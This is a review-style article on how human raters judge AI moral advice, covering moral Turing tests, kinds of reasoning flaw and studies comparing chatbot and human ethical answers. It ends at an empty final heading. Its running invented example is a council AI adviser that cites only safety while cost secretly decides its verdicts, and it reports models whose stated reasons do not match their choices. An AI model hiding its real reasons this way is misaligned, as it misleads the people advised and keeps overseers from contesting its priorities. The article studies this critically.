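# Detecting flawed AI moral reasoning with human evaluators

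## What evaluators of AI moral reasoning have to judge

People ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much they owe an estranged parent. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from an enormous number of examples, and it replies with a recommendation and some reasons. By 2018 philosophers were already discussing such a helper, which they called an "artificial moral advisor". Evaluating one means finding out whether its moral reasoning is good, and human readers have done much of this work by judging its answers.

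*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethical competence of language models, and estimates that the number of such papers doubles about every 14 months. All but one of the papers scored verdicts, meaning the model's conclusion about what is right or what someone should do. Researchers collected the model's reasons in 33 of them and judged the quality of the reasoning in 27, nearly always with human readers. None of the researchers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones behind its verdict.

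That gap matters to anyone who relies on the advice because, as Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises an argument by Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance, the production of acceptable answers, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A reader sees only the model's performance and has to guess whether it is morally competent.

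### An adviser that cites only safety

In an invented case, an 84-year-old woman lives alone and has fallen twice in the past year. Her mind is clear, she knows she may fall again, and she wants to stay in her own home. The local council will pay for either daily visits from carers or a place in residential care, and the visits would cost it more. Her son describes this to an AI adviser that the council provides and asks what the family should do.

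The adviser recommends residential care and gives her safety as the only reason. It says that she has fallen twice, that nobody is in the house at night, and that a residential home has night staff. All of this is true, but the adviser's recommendations depend on cost, which its answers never mention. Where visiting carers are cheaper, it tells equally frail people to stay at home. This could happen without anyone intending it, since a model trained on a council's past decisions could learn the pattern from them.

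Cost is a hidden moral priority in this case, meaning a consistent weighting of interests or values that drives a system's verdicts but is missing from its stated reasons.

### The parts of a moral answer

A reader can separately examine four parts of a moral answer: the assumed facts, the considerations (features of the situation that count for or against an option), the weight given to each consideration, and the verdict. In the adviser's answer, the facts are the falls and the empty house. Safety is the only consideration, so it carries all the stated weight, and the verdict is to move.

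Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning in nearly the same way, but also require the recommendation to be consistent with the weighing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add the ability to recognise what information is missing. For example, the council's adviser never asked why the woman fell, although a fall caused by a loose rug calls for different advice from one caused by a failing heart.

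An answer can be strong in one part and weak in another, which is why a single overall score loses so much. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare pairs of answers to twelve published moral scenarios, with separate questions about features, weights, reasons, conclusions and missing information. The answers came from six language models and from members of the public, whose best efforts the researchers had picked out. Raters judged GPT-4o significantly better than the human answers on everything except drawing an overall conclusion. Llama 3.3 was the only model to beat the humans at conclusions, and it had no significant advantage at identifying the morally important features. (A significant result for one model and a null result for another do not prove that the two differ, and both models are long superseded.)

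The second experiment had a more worrying result. Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones. Real requests for advice are more like these scenarios. The son might mention, halfway through a long message about the house, that his mother tripped both times on the same rug.

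Weight is the hardest of the four parts to judge from a written response. Kilov and colleagues asked each respondent to divide 100 points among the features they had identified. This makes the stated weights explicit, but they may differ from the weights actually used. The council's adviser could assign all 100 points to safety and still make recommendations based on cost.

### The moral Turing test

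The best-known proposal for judging machine morality avoids these parts. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator holds a written conversation with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the game into a "moral Turing test" in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) by restricting the conversation to morality. A machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators "cannot identify the machine at above chance accuracy" (quoted in Stahl, *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, 2004). The test was attractive because it lets researchers proceed without settling on ethical standards, which philosophers disagree about.

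Allen, Varner and Zinser noted that a machine could fail the moral Turing test by behaving better than a person would, since judges might then recognise it as a machine. They proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say whether the machine or the human is morally better. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the approach measures talk rather than action. Someone can be excellent at explaining why helping others is right and never help anyone. Allen, Varner and Zinser had a version in which the interrogator compares descriptions of actions by a human and a machine, but Thomas and Hussain reply that a description of an action is not the action. The objection is serious for a robot or an autonomous software agent, but it has less force for an adviser, because an adviser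 does good or harm through its advice.

A more important weakness here is that both versions measure a machine against a person, and people reason badly in predictable ways. Kilov and colleagues draw an analogy with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, a machine with the usual human moral blind spots could pass the original test because of them. Judges in the comparative version would also miss these blind spots if they shared them.

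### Four tasks for a judge

Human judges in research on AI moral advice perform at least four different tasks, which studies often conflate. Snoswell and colleagues found some form of moral Turing test in 7 of the 69 papers they reviewed. They describe the usual goal as determining "which is human, or which is more ethical", which are two separate tasks.

| Task | What the judge has to go on | What the judge has to decide |
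|---|---|---|
| Source identification | One answer, or a pair | Whether a human or an AI wrote it |
| Quality rating | One answer, or a pair | How good it is, or which is better |
| Flaw detection | One answer | Whether it contains a moral reasoning error, whoever wrote it |
| Inferring a priority | Many verdicts, with the facts of each case | Which weighting of interests explains them |

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested the first two separately in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. US adults compared the quality of paired short moral explanations without knowing that a language model had written one of each pair. They tried to identify the model's explanations only afterwards. They preferred the model's explanations but also identified them more often than chance, so the model passed the comparative test and failed the original one.

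One of those pairs also shows how different both tasks are from flaw detection. In the one-sentence scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The human passage condemns the gunman for robbing "a hard-working person". The model's passage appeals to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Nothing in the scenario indicates that the victim works hard or handed over any money. A judge can guess both authors correctly from the style, and can prefer either passage, without noticing these invented facts. They don't affect the conclusion here, because threatening someone with a gun is wrong whatever the victim does for a living. In the care case, a similarly small invented fact, such as that the woman has no neighbours who could look in on her, might determine the conclusion.

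Conversely, a reader who notices that the adviser's answer ignores the woman's own wish has learned nothing about its author, since a tired social worker could have written the same paragraph. Or suppose a judge compares the adviser's answer with one that reads, in full, "It's her life, leave her alone." The judge may reasonably prefer the adviser's answer because it deals with the falls, but that preference doesn't show that the answer is free of error.

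Inferring a priority is harder still, because the evidence is not in the answer. Careful reading will not reveal the role of cost in the advice the son received. Even noticing the missing wish does not help much, because the adviser could add a sentence saying that her wish matters but her safety outweighs it. The answer would then look complete, but cost would still determine the advice. An auditor with several hundred of the adviser's verdicts and the price of each option could find the pattern without reading the justifications, but would not know whether they contained false statements.

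### Kinds of flaw

Moral reasoning can be flawed in several ways, and a reader who is good at spotting one kind of flaw may be poor at spotting another. Nearly half of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed analyse errors in some way, and several distinguish misunderstanding the facts from misapplying a principle. Variations on the care case illustrate each of the kinds that matter here.

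- A missing stakeholder. The adviser recommends that the woman stay at home with her daughter sleeping there every night, and leaves the effect on the daughter out of account.
- A false factual premise. The adviser recommends residential care on the ground that people there do not fall. They do.
- A verdict that does not follow from the reasons. The answer contains the principle that a clear-headed adult should decide where she lives unless she endangers others, and the observation that this woman endangers nobody. It ends with a recommendation to move her against her will.
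- Inconsistent treatment of like cases. The adviser tells a man with the same falls, the same home and the same wish to stay where he is.
- A hidden moral priority. The adviser justifies the move by safety alone, while cost settles its verdicts.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports the third kind in a study of 13 models, in some of which the stated justification did not match the chosen action. Nearly all of the models used the vocabulary of advanced moral reasoning whatever the dilemma. Such language can make a mismatch harder to see, because a reader who has just agreed with a fine principle may not check what follows from it.

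There is also evidence that models make inconsistent moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar, who are generally optimistic about these systems, cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

A reader can find a missing stakeholder or a broken inference from the question and answer alone. Finding a false premise requires some outside knowledge, and finding inconsistency or a hidden priority requires more answers. Judged by its stated reasons, the council's adviser looks inconsistent because it sends one frail person into residential care for her safety and leaves another, just as frail, at home. But the verdicts follow a consistent pattern once the auditor takes prices into account. An erratic system could give the same two answers as one with a hidden priority, so evaluators need further cases to tell them apart.

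### Flaws and reasonable disagreements

A reader may dislike an answer that has no flaw. Two careful people who agree on every fact about the woman may still disagree about what should happen, one putting her safety first and the other her wish to live where she chooses. Snoswell and colleagues, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity. They would therefore expect a machine to be reasonable, as people in a plural society expect of each other. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range and can justify them with adequate reasons. It is consistent across morally similar situations, and any mistakes it makes are reasonable.

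A rough way to apply this is to ask whether someone who agrees with the verdict should also object. Someone who favours residential care should still reject the claim that residents do not fall. Someone who thinks a council with a limited budget is right to consider cost should still object if the adviser hides that it did so, because the son cannot contest a reason he never sees. If the only complaint is that safety got too much weight, and it comes from someone who would have weighed things differently, it is a disagreement, provided the adviser is open about the weighting and applies it again in the next case.

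Omissions are harder to judge. Zhu and Lazar argue that leaving out a relevant consideration does not by itself show that a model is incompetent, since no analysis of a dilemma can include everything. They support this with an experiment on 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. When three leading models wrote their own checklists, these captured 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72%. The measure looks lenient, since a very small and dated model's checklist also reached 81%, but the gap still suggests that models can identify considerations they leave out of their answers.

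This is little comfort to the son, who receives the answer without the checklist. An evaluator judging advice could reasonably count an omission as a flaw when the missing consideration might have changed the verdict. By that standard, leaving out the woman's wish to stay at home is clearly a flaw, but leaving out the carers' preference for a shorter drive is not. Other omissions are open to dispute, such as the interests of people further down the council's waiting list. For these, test designers have to decide in advance what they will count as an error, which is difficult when people disagree about the right answer itself.

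## What moral Turing tests found and what they did not test

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have asked people to compare language models' answers to moral questions with human answers. The researchers usually blinded the judges to who or what had written each answer. The judges mostly rated the models' answers as highly as the human ones or higher. The human answers came first from students and the general public, and in later work from a philosopher who writes a newspaper advice column. Whether these results show that the models also reasoned better depends on what the researchers asked the judges to do.

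### Against students and the public

Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course the same ten short scenarios and asked why each act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as shooting a dog, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters picked the best student answers, but the researchers used GPT-4's first answer to each scenario. They capped GPT-4's answers at 600 characters because it wrote much more than the students did, but its answers were still longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324.

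Participants compared each pair of answers on ten qualities, choosing one answer or "no preference". Choosing the student's answer counted as +1 and choosing GPT-4's as −1, so a participant's score on each quality could range from −10 to +10. The median score was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement with the answer, and −1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and which author seemed the better person. GPT-4 had no significant lead on compassion, emotion or bias. Its overall lead was larger for moral offences than for breaches of convention.

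These margins are modest. Someone who prefers GPT-4 on six pairs and the student on three, with one tie, scores −3. The researchers report a large effect for overall quality (r = −0.64), but that statistic mostly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, and it can be large even when nearly everyone's preference is slight.

The abstract gives a sample of 299, but the analysis covers 286 people. The gap matches the 13 who finished the survey and then failed its attention or comprehension questions. Only seven of the 286 guessed, before anyone mentioned a computer, that some of the answers were not human. Once the researchers had told them that a chatbot wrote one answer in each pair, the share who picked it out ranged from 58% to 82% depending on the scenario. (For two models of the older GPT-3.5 family, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, report rates of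 64% and 71%.)

A student's few sentences are easy to outdo. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used progressively harder comparisons in two studies, both described from the preprint in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations from other people.

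### Against a professional ethicist

In their second study, Dillion's group compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder, 900 participants rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas, and GPT-4o scored higher than Appiah on every measure except nuance, where there was no significant difference. Participants in both studies often recognised the AI's text, so the models failed the original test even though they passed the comparative one, as GPT-4 had done against the students.

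Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the preprint's claim that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". In the preprint's title, GPT-4o "outperforms" the ethicist at giving moral guidance. The published title uses the weaker claim that it "rivals" him in "perceived moral expertise", which is closer to what the raters measured.

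GPT-4o's training data may overlap with some of the columns used to test it, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. For their own tests, they chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published between May and August 2023. They used a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, so it could not have been trained on Appiah's answers. They gave the model one of his other replies as a sample of his style and adjusted their instructions until its answers matched his in length and layout. Appiah's answers averaged 343 words and GPT-4's averaged 323.

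The pilot for this work first appeared as a working paper by Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, which gives the raw counts. Its three panels of raters were lay people from an online survey platform, MBA students at the Wharton School, and experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. Some raters scored the usefulness of one answer per dilemma from 1 to 7, while others saw both answers and chose the more useful one.

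| Panel | Mean usefulness: Appiah | Mean usefulness: GPT-4 | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55.5%) |

GPT-4 won 57% of the choices overall, but only the lay panel had a statistically significant preference for it. The usefulness scores were nearly tied, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.11 points across the whole sample (95% CI −0.26 to 0.48).

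The expert result is much less certain than the table suggests. According to the 2026 paper, 17 experts responded, but six of them scored single answers, so the other eleven made all 110 choices. The confidence interval for their odds of choosing GPT-4 runs from 0.51 to 3.00, or about 34% to 75% of the time. These data are consistent with either a clear preference for Appiah among ethics experts or a strong preference for GPT-4. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power but still write that the pilot "established" that experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable, when at most it established that a small panel did not reveal a difference.

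### Choosing an adviser and choosing an answer

The main experiment tested whether 642 lay people would accept such advice on the same 20 dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI such as ChatGPT in 72.6% of cases. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the same answers without labels and chose Appiah's 46.3% of the time.

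Meincke and colleagues describe the fall from 72.6% to 53.2% as a reduction in algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform as well as people. But the two groups answered different questions. The people who saw no advice said whom they would like to hear from, while the others said which of two texts was more useful. Someone might sensibly want a human adviser and still think the machine's paragraph is better. The researchers concede that the change in wording may explain part of the fall. Because of a programming error, the attention checks planned for after each dilemma also never ran.

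The comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers is less confounded, because only the labels differed. Hiding the labels moved about seven in every hundred choices from Appiah to GPT-4. The paper's abstract also describes the remaining 46.3% as algorithm aversion, which is odd, because people who don't know which answer came from an algorithm can hardly be avoiding it.

On four of the dilemmas, support for the AI was lower among people who had read its advice than among people who had not read any. These were lighter questions, such as whether early arrivals may reserve beach spots by leaving their things there. Appiah had told readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract. This exploratory finding suggests that raters reward a definite instruction when they want one, whether or not the reasons behind it are any better.

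### What the ratings measured

Meincke and colleagues say their results affirm that AI can give expert-quality ethical advice, and they conclude that the debate should move on to whether people will trust it. This follows only if answers that people find useful are also well reasoned.

In the undergraduate study the connection is weak because the questions were so easy. Everyone knows that robbing a stranger at gunpoint is wrong, so evaluators could only compare how well each author explained why. One explanation can be more articulate than another without weighing interests any better, since there is hardly anything to weigh. Aharoni and colleagues caution that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral offences from breaches of convention, and they suggest repeating the test with harder topics and with answers from graduate students or faculty in philosophy. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived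 Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to their paper, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style.

Appiah's dilemmas are harder and he is a much better opponent, but Terwiesch and Meincke measured usefulness. They defend this choice by arguing that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so the natural judge is the person who has to act. They admit that they treated usefulness as one thing when it probably has several parts, such as being compassionate or easy to act on. Sound reasoning might be one of those parts, but we can't tell how much it contributed to the scores.

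Ratings of usefulness to the person asking also don't measure how the advice affects anyone else. The researchers told raters to imagine being the reader who had sent in the question. One of the 20 letters came from a woman who knew that her friend mistreated nannies and was torn between confronting the friend and keeping her social circle. Advice that helps her keep the friendship could be very useful to her and do nothing for the nannies. Likewise, in the care case from the previous section, the son might rate the adviser's answer highly because it settles his problem, but his mother, who would have to move, would not be rating it.

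Another difficulty is that developers train these models partly on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which pushes the models towards text that people rate highly. Terwiesch and Meincke say that GPT-4's scores might be a direct result of this training, because it probably discourages controversial statements. If so, a high rating is weaker evidence of good reasoning in a model than in a person. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, since a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

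Averaging the scores adds to the problem. As the working paper points out, advice that half the raters score 1 and half score 7 averages 4, which is lower than advice that everyone scores 5. An answer that repeats what most people already believe is therefore likely to do well, even when most people are wrong.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it is "wrongheaded" to trust the average judgment of casual crowd workers over Appiah's. The times recorded in the working paper partly support his complaint. Lay people choosing between paired answers took a median of 29 minutes over about ten dilemmas. At a typical reading speed of around 240 words a minute, reading the answers alone would take nearly all of that time, leaving almost none for the letters or the closing questionnaire. The experts took about four minutes per dilemma, which is enough to read everything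 once but not to check one answer against the letter line by line.

### An error nobody asked about

Terwiesch and Meincke print one of the letters with GPT-4's reply, which contains a mistake that such a check would catch. The letter is from a 44-year-old man whose trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. His spouse, a doctor who works long hours, believes his story that he is a consultant. He writes that he has repeatedly assured his spouse that his income is secure and that there is no need for them both to work, but that his spouse continues out of passion for the job.

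GPT-4's reply includes the objection that the spouse could have chosen whether to work so hard, "knowing there was a safety net". But the man had already told the spouse that there was one, and lied about where the money came from. The objection could perhaps be defended, since a trust fund is safer to rely on than a consultant's fees, but the reply doesn't include that argument. It also presents the secret as withheld information, with no mention of the invented job, which is arguably the worst part of what he did.

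The advice that he should tell the truth may well be right. A rater could have noticed both problems and still found the reply useful, or could have noticed neither, and no survey question would have distinguished the two cases. Appiah's answers may also have had faults, and nobody asked raters about those either.

Meincke and colleagues recruited experts partly because lay people "might miss nuanced ethical issues or subtle flaws" in a model's reasoning. But the experts did the same task as everyone else, so the results don't show whether they caught anything that the lay people missed.

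### Why a preference rate cannot measure flaw detection

The underlying problem is that none of these researchers planted flaws, that is, put errors into answers on purpose to count how many raters noticed. Terwiesch and Meincke raise a version of this objection, that random guessing would also have produced a tie between Appiah and GPT-4. They reply that the lay people spent a reasonable time on the task and showed a significant preference, and that the experts described guessing the source as hard work.

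This is fair evidence that the raters were trying, but it doesn't show that they could tell good moral reasoning from bad. Similarly, finding that a new drug does as well as an old one means little unless the trial could have exposed a drug that doesn't work. A moral Turing test could check its raters by including a few answers with known errors. If raters scored those as highly as the rest, we could learn very little about reasoning from a tie between Appiah and GPT-4.

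The preference rate can't stand in for such a check, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose readers choose the AI's answer 60% of the time when they notice nothing wrong with it, and 30% of the time when they notice a flaw. If they notice a flaw in one AI answer in ten, they will choose the AI 57% of the time (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%), which matches the overall figure in the pilot. But they could notice a flaw in one answer in ten because a tenth of the answers are flawed and they catch every case, or because half are flawed and they catch only a fifth of them.

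| AI answers with a flaw | Share of those flaws that readers notice | AI answers where readers notice a flaw | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 57% |

The preference rate depends on how often flaws occur multiplied by how often readers notice them, and it can't separate the two. An adviser that errs in one answer in ten, with readers who catch every flaw, gets the same result as an adviser that errs in half its answers, with readers who catch one flaw in five. If researchers plant the flaws themselves, they know how many there are and can calculate the share that readers catch.

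### Longer conversations and newer models

All three groups tested single answers, from a few sentences to about 300 words, and the judges could not ask follow-up questions. A newspaper columnist also answers only once, but a chatbot can be questioned further, and some faults only appear under questioning. For example, the doctor's husband could have pointed out that the doctor already knew about the safety net, and the model would have had to defend its argument or drop it. The format also didn't test whether the models could pick out the relevant details in a long, messy account, a task at which Kilov and colleagues found several of them worse than ordinary people.

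The models tested are also old. The paper by Meincke and colleagues appeared in March 2026 but tested a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The results could understate or overstate what newer models can do. Newer models may make fewer errors, but they may also write more convincingly, which would make the remaining errors harder to see.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), a more recent study, partly addresses this. It scores human and model answers out of 100 on fourteen criteria from three traditions of moral philosophy. Human answers average 74, compared with 83 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 84 for Qwen 3.5 and 89 for GPT-5. GPT-5 beats the human answers on every criterion, with one of its largest leads on practical wisdom (79 against 59). These newer models therefore lead on more than usefulness. But the criteria cover matters such as honesty, duty and long-term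 utility, and none measures whether an answer gets the facts of the case right, so the trust-fund reply could score well on all fourteen.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) extends the comparison to longer exchanges. People again preferred the AI, but neither kind of advice changed the choices they made when real rewards were attached.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how much people rely on AI advisers, has the most useful design for testing how people judge reasons. The researchers started with 200 everyday dilemmas. Two leading models agreed on which two values were in conflict in 37 of them, and the researchers kept the 18 that both models also rated as everyday, open to disagreement and a good fit to those values. GPT-5.5 then wrote four replies of 35 to 50 words to each dilemma, one for each combination of two recommendations and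 two values. A reader can therefore get the recommendation she favours for a reason she rejects, or the other way round. This lets the study separate reactions to the recommendation from reactions to the reason, which an overall preference between two complete answers would combine. The design doesn't test whether people can detect flaws, because the replies differ in the value they appeal to and not in whether the argument works.

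### What blind preference is still evidence of

A defender of these studies can reply that these criticisms ask too much of them. Judges who didn't know which answers came from the AI could not have favoured them for that reason, and when Meincke and colleagues did label the answers, the labels made judges rate the AI's less favourably. The judges were also varied, including clergy, business students, academics and a sample representative of US adults. The result also does not depend on Appiah. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. People found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

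If the models had regularly recommended something cruel, overlooked the person most obviously affected or contradicted themselves from one sentence to the next, some of these groups would surely have marked them down. Crude, visible flaws are therefore unlikely to have been common in the tested answers. Even the comparison with undergraduates is informative for most people with a moral problem, since they can't consult Appiah and their alternative may be a friend's quick opinion.

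Having many varied judges adds less evidence than it seems to, though. Aharoni and colleagues used one GPT-4 answer per scenario, and Terwiesch and Meincke used one per dilemma. Recruiting more raters gives a more precise estimate of how people react to those ten or twenty texts, but little information about the next answer the model will write. Varied judges can also miss the same flaw. A pastor, an MBA student and a retired teacher who read the council adviser's answer about the 84-year-old woman would all see a clear, considerate case for residential care. They might all prefer it to a social worker's hurried note, and none of them could tell that the recommendation depended on cost.

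Real models have faults that no single answer reveals. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research on omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing over acting. The models showed this bias more strongly than people do, and they also had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" answers that people did not share. Maier, one of the researchers, noted that people rate AI advice slightly above an expert ethicist's, but warned that "this does not mean that their advice is actually more sound".

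## How wording, length and the supposed author affect ratings

Raters can only assess the reasoning in a moral answer through its prose. Two answers can have the same facts, considerations and verdict but differ in length, warmth, spelling or named author. These differences don't make the advice sounder, but each can change the rating. One reader may see a fluent answer as intelligent, while another may suspect that a machine wrote it and rate it lower. Longer answers may deserve some of their advantage in ratings, because they have more room for considerations that matter.

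### Style as an explanation for GPT-4's advantage

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and colleagues published *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the finding by Aharoni and colleagues that US adults preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of students. The title is a causal claim, which implies that raters would have thought less of GPT-4 if it had given the same reasons in plainer words. The abstract restates the original experiment and does not describe a new one that changed the wording and kept the reasons fixed.

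Testing the claim requires an experiment of that kind, because GPT-4 wrote one answer in each of the original ten pairs and a student wrote the other. Anything else that set GPT-4's answers apart, such as better reasons or 25% more text, would correlate with the preference just as well as style does, and measuring vocabulary more carefully wouldn't solve this problem. The title is best read as a plausible hypothesis.

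*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it either. In this survey, 758 people imagined taking a dilemma to a chatbot. Those who saw chatbots as likeable and intelligent also tended to see them as morally capable. But nobody rated an actual answer, and each person gave both opinions in one sitting, so a generally favourable attitude to chatbots could explain the link.

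A direct test would write each answer in four versions, with sound or flawed reasoning and in polished or plain prose. Suppose raters scored them out of 7 as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Polished prose | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Flawed reasoning | 5.4 | 4.6 |

These raters do notice the flaw, which lowers an answer's rating by 0.4 points in either style. But polish raises the rating by 0.8 points, so a polished answer with the flaw scores higher than a plain answer without it. A study that compared only those two versions, for example by pairing a chatbot's polished but flawed answer with a student's plain, sound one, would find a clear preference for the worse reasoning.

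### Guesses about the author

Readers who don't know who wrote an answer will often guess, and the guess may affect what they think of it. Garcia and colleagues studied this with 60 short scenarios. A third had no moral content, a third were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and a third were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, gave a yes-or-no answer and a justification for each scenario.

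New participants then each read about 46 of these answers. For every answer, they judged whether a human or an AI wrote it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. The agreement score was the average of the two agreement ratings.

Participants guessed the source correctly about two-thirds of the time, relying heavily on surface features. Short answers, typos and first-person pronouns all made participants more likely to say "human". Words such as "additionally" and "appropriate" suggested a machine, the second because the models tended to repeat the wording of the question. Length and typos had no detectable effect on agreement, though, and first-person pronouns had one in only one of the three sets of answers. (The paper's abstract is looser, and lists these features among the cues that influenced both.)

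Participants agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. The experiment can't establish whether this belief lowered their agreement or their disagreement led to the belief, though the result is usually described as a bias against AI. Participants judged both the source and the content of each text, so someone who found a justification repellent may have concluded that no human could have written it. The researchers also paid a bonus for each correct identification, which made participants think about authorship more than they would in ordinary reading.

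The study's other main result is that participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones in personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues combine the two findings into a paradox, in which people prefer the machine's moral reasoning while believing that a human wrote it. The separate results for each model make this less convincing, because in personal dilemmas the preference for AI answers was significant only for davinci-003, and the penalty for supposed AI authorship was significant only for davinci-002.

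A simpler possible explanation for the preference is that davinci-003 may have scored higher by saying "no" more often, without giving better justifications. In personal dilemmas it was less willing than people were to sacrifice someone, and many participants rejected such sacrifices too. Agreement with the verdict made up half of the agreement score.

The models are long obsolete, and Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of that generation. They expect the penalty for supposed AI authorship to persist with newer models because it depends on how people see machines in general, but they say this needs testing.

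### The same advice under two labels

Assigning author labels at random avoids the problem of telling whether beliefs about the author affect ratings or the reverse. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, showed UK adults short pieces of moral advice attributed to either human experts or AI advisers. The recommendation and its one-sentence justification were identical in both cases. In one dilemma, the adviser said whether a man should smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding the people hiding with it.

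In two experiments, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, people trusted the supposed AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. The difference in trust remained after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Apart from chance, only the label and its accompanying short description could have caused these differences.

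But the participants rated the adviser rather than the argument. Someone can reasonably think an answer is sound and still hesitate to trust its author next time. Participants expected to disagree with an AI more often in future, even when they had agreed with it once. The disclosure experiment by Meincke and colleagues provides better evidence about the answers themselves. Hiding the labels moved about seven choices in a hundred towards GPT-4.

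Neither experiment shows how a label affects flaw detection. People who distrust an AI might read its answers more carefully and catch more errors, or they might just complain more, even about sound answers.

The last study by Myers and Everett suggests that hiding the source of advice may not stop people from guessing it. The study described four advisers to 377 people only by their verdicts on three versions of a dilemma about killing one colleague to save the rest. One adviser always recommended the killing, one never did, and two changed their minds between versions. Participants rated how far they trusted each adviser before learning that at least one was an AI. When asked which was most likely to be the AI, 48.5% chose the adviser who always recommended the killing, about twice the share expected from random guessing.

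People form beliefs about the author even when they have no prose to judge by. They expect a machine to be utilitarian, that is, to favour whatever produces the most good overall, even if one person is harmed. Garcia and colleagues also found this expectation. Their participants took words such as "save" and "lives" as signs of an AI author, although the models were no more utilitarian than the people.

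### Warm and businesslike chatbots

Tone does not seem to push ratings in the same direction every time, which makes it harder to correct for. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant first chatted about stress for about six minutes with a bot that was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal and efficient. The bot then gave a scripted recommendation on a moral dilemma, which either accepted harm to one person for the sake of more people or refused to cause harm.

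Tone alone made little difference to whether people saw the bot as a moral agent or as capable of moral emotion, but its effect depended on the stakes. When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to trust the warm bot more. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal bot with more moral agency and more capacity for moral emotion, particularly when it recommended the trade-off.

This evidence is fairly thin. Two tones, two levels of severity and two recommendations make eight groups of about 56 people each, which is small for detecting effects that depend on combinations of these factors. The participants were also mostly young, urban and well educated. Still, if the pattern is even roughly right, researchers have to make the competing answers to each dilemma sound alike before anyone rates them, because deducting a set number of points for warmth afterwards won't correct the ratings.

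### Matching length and wording

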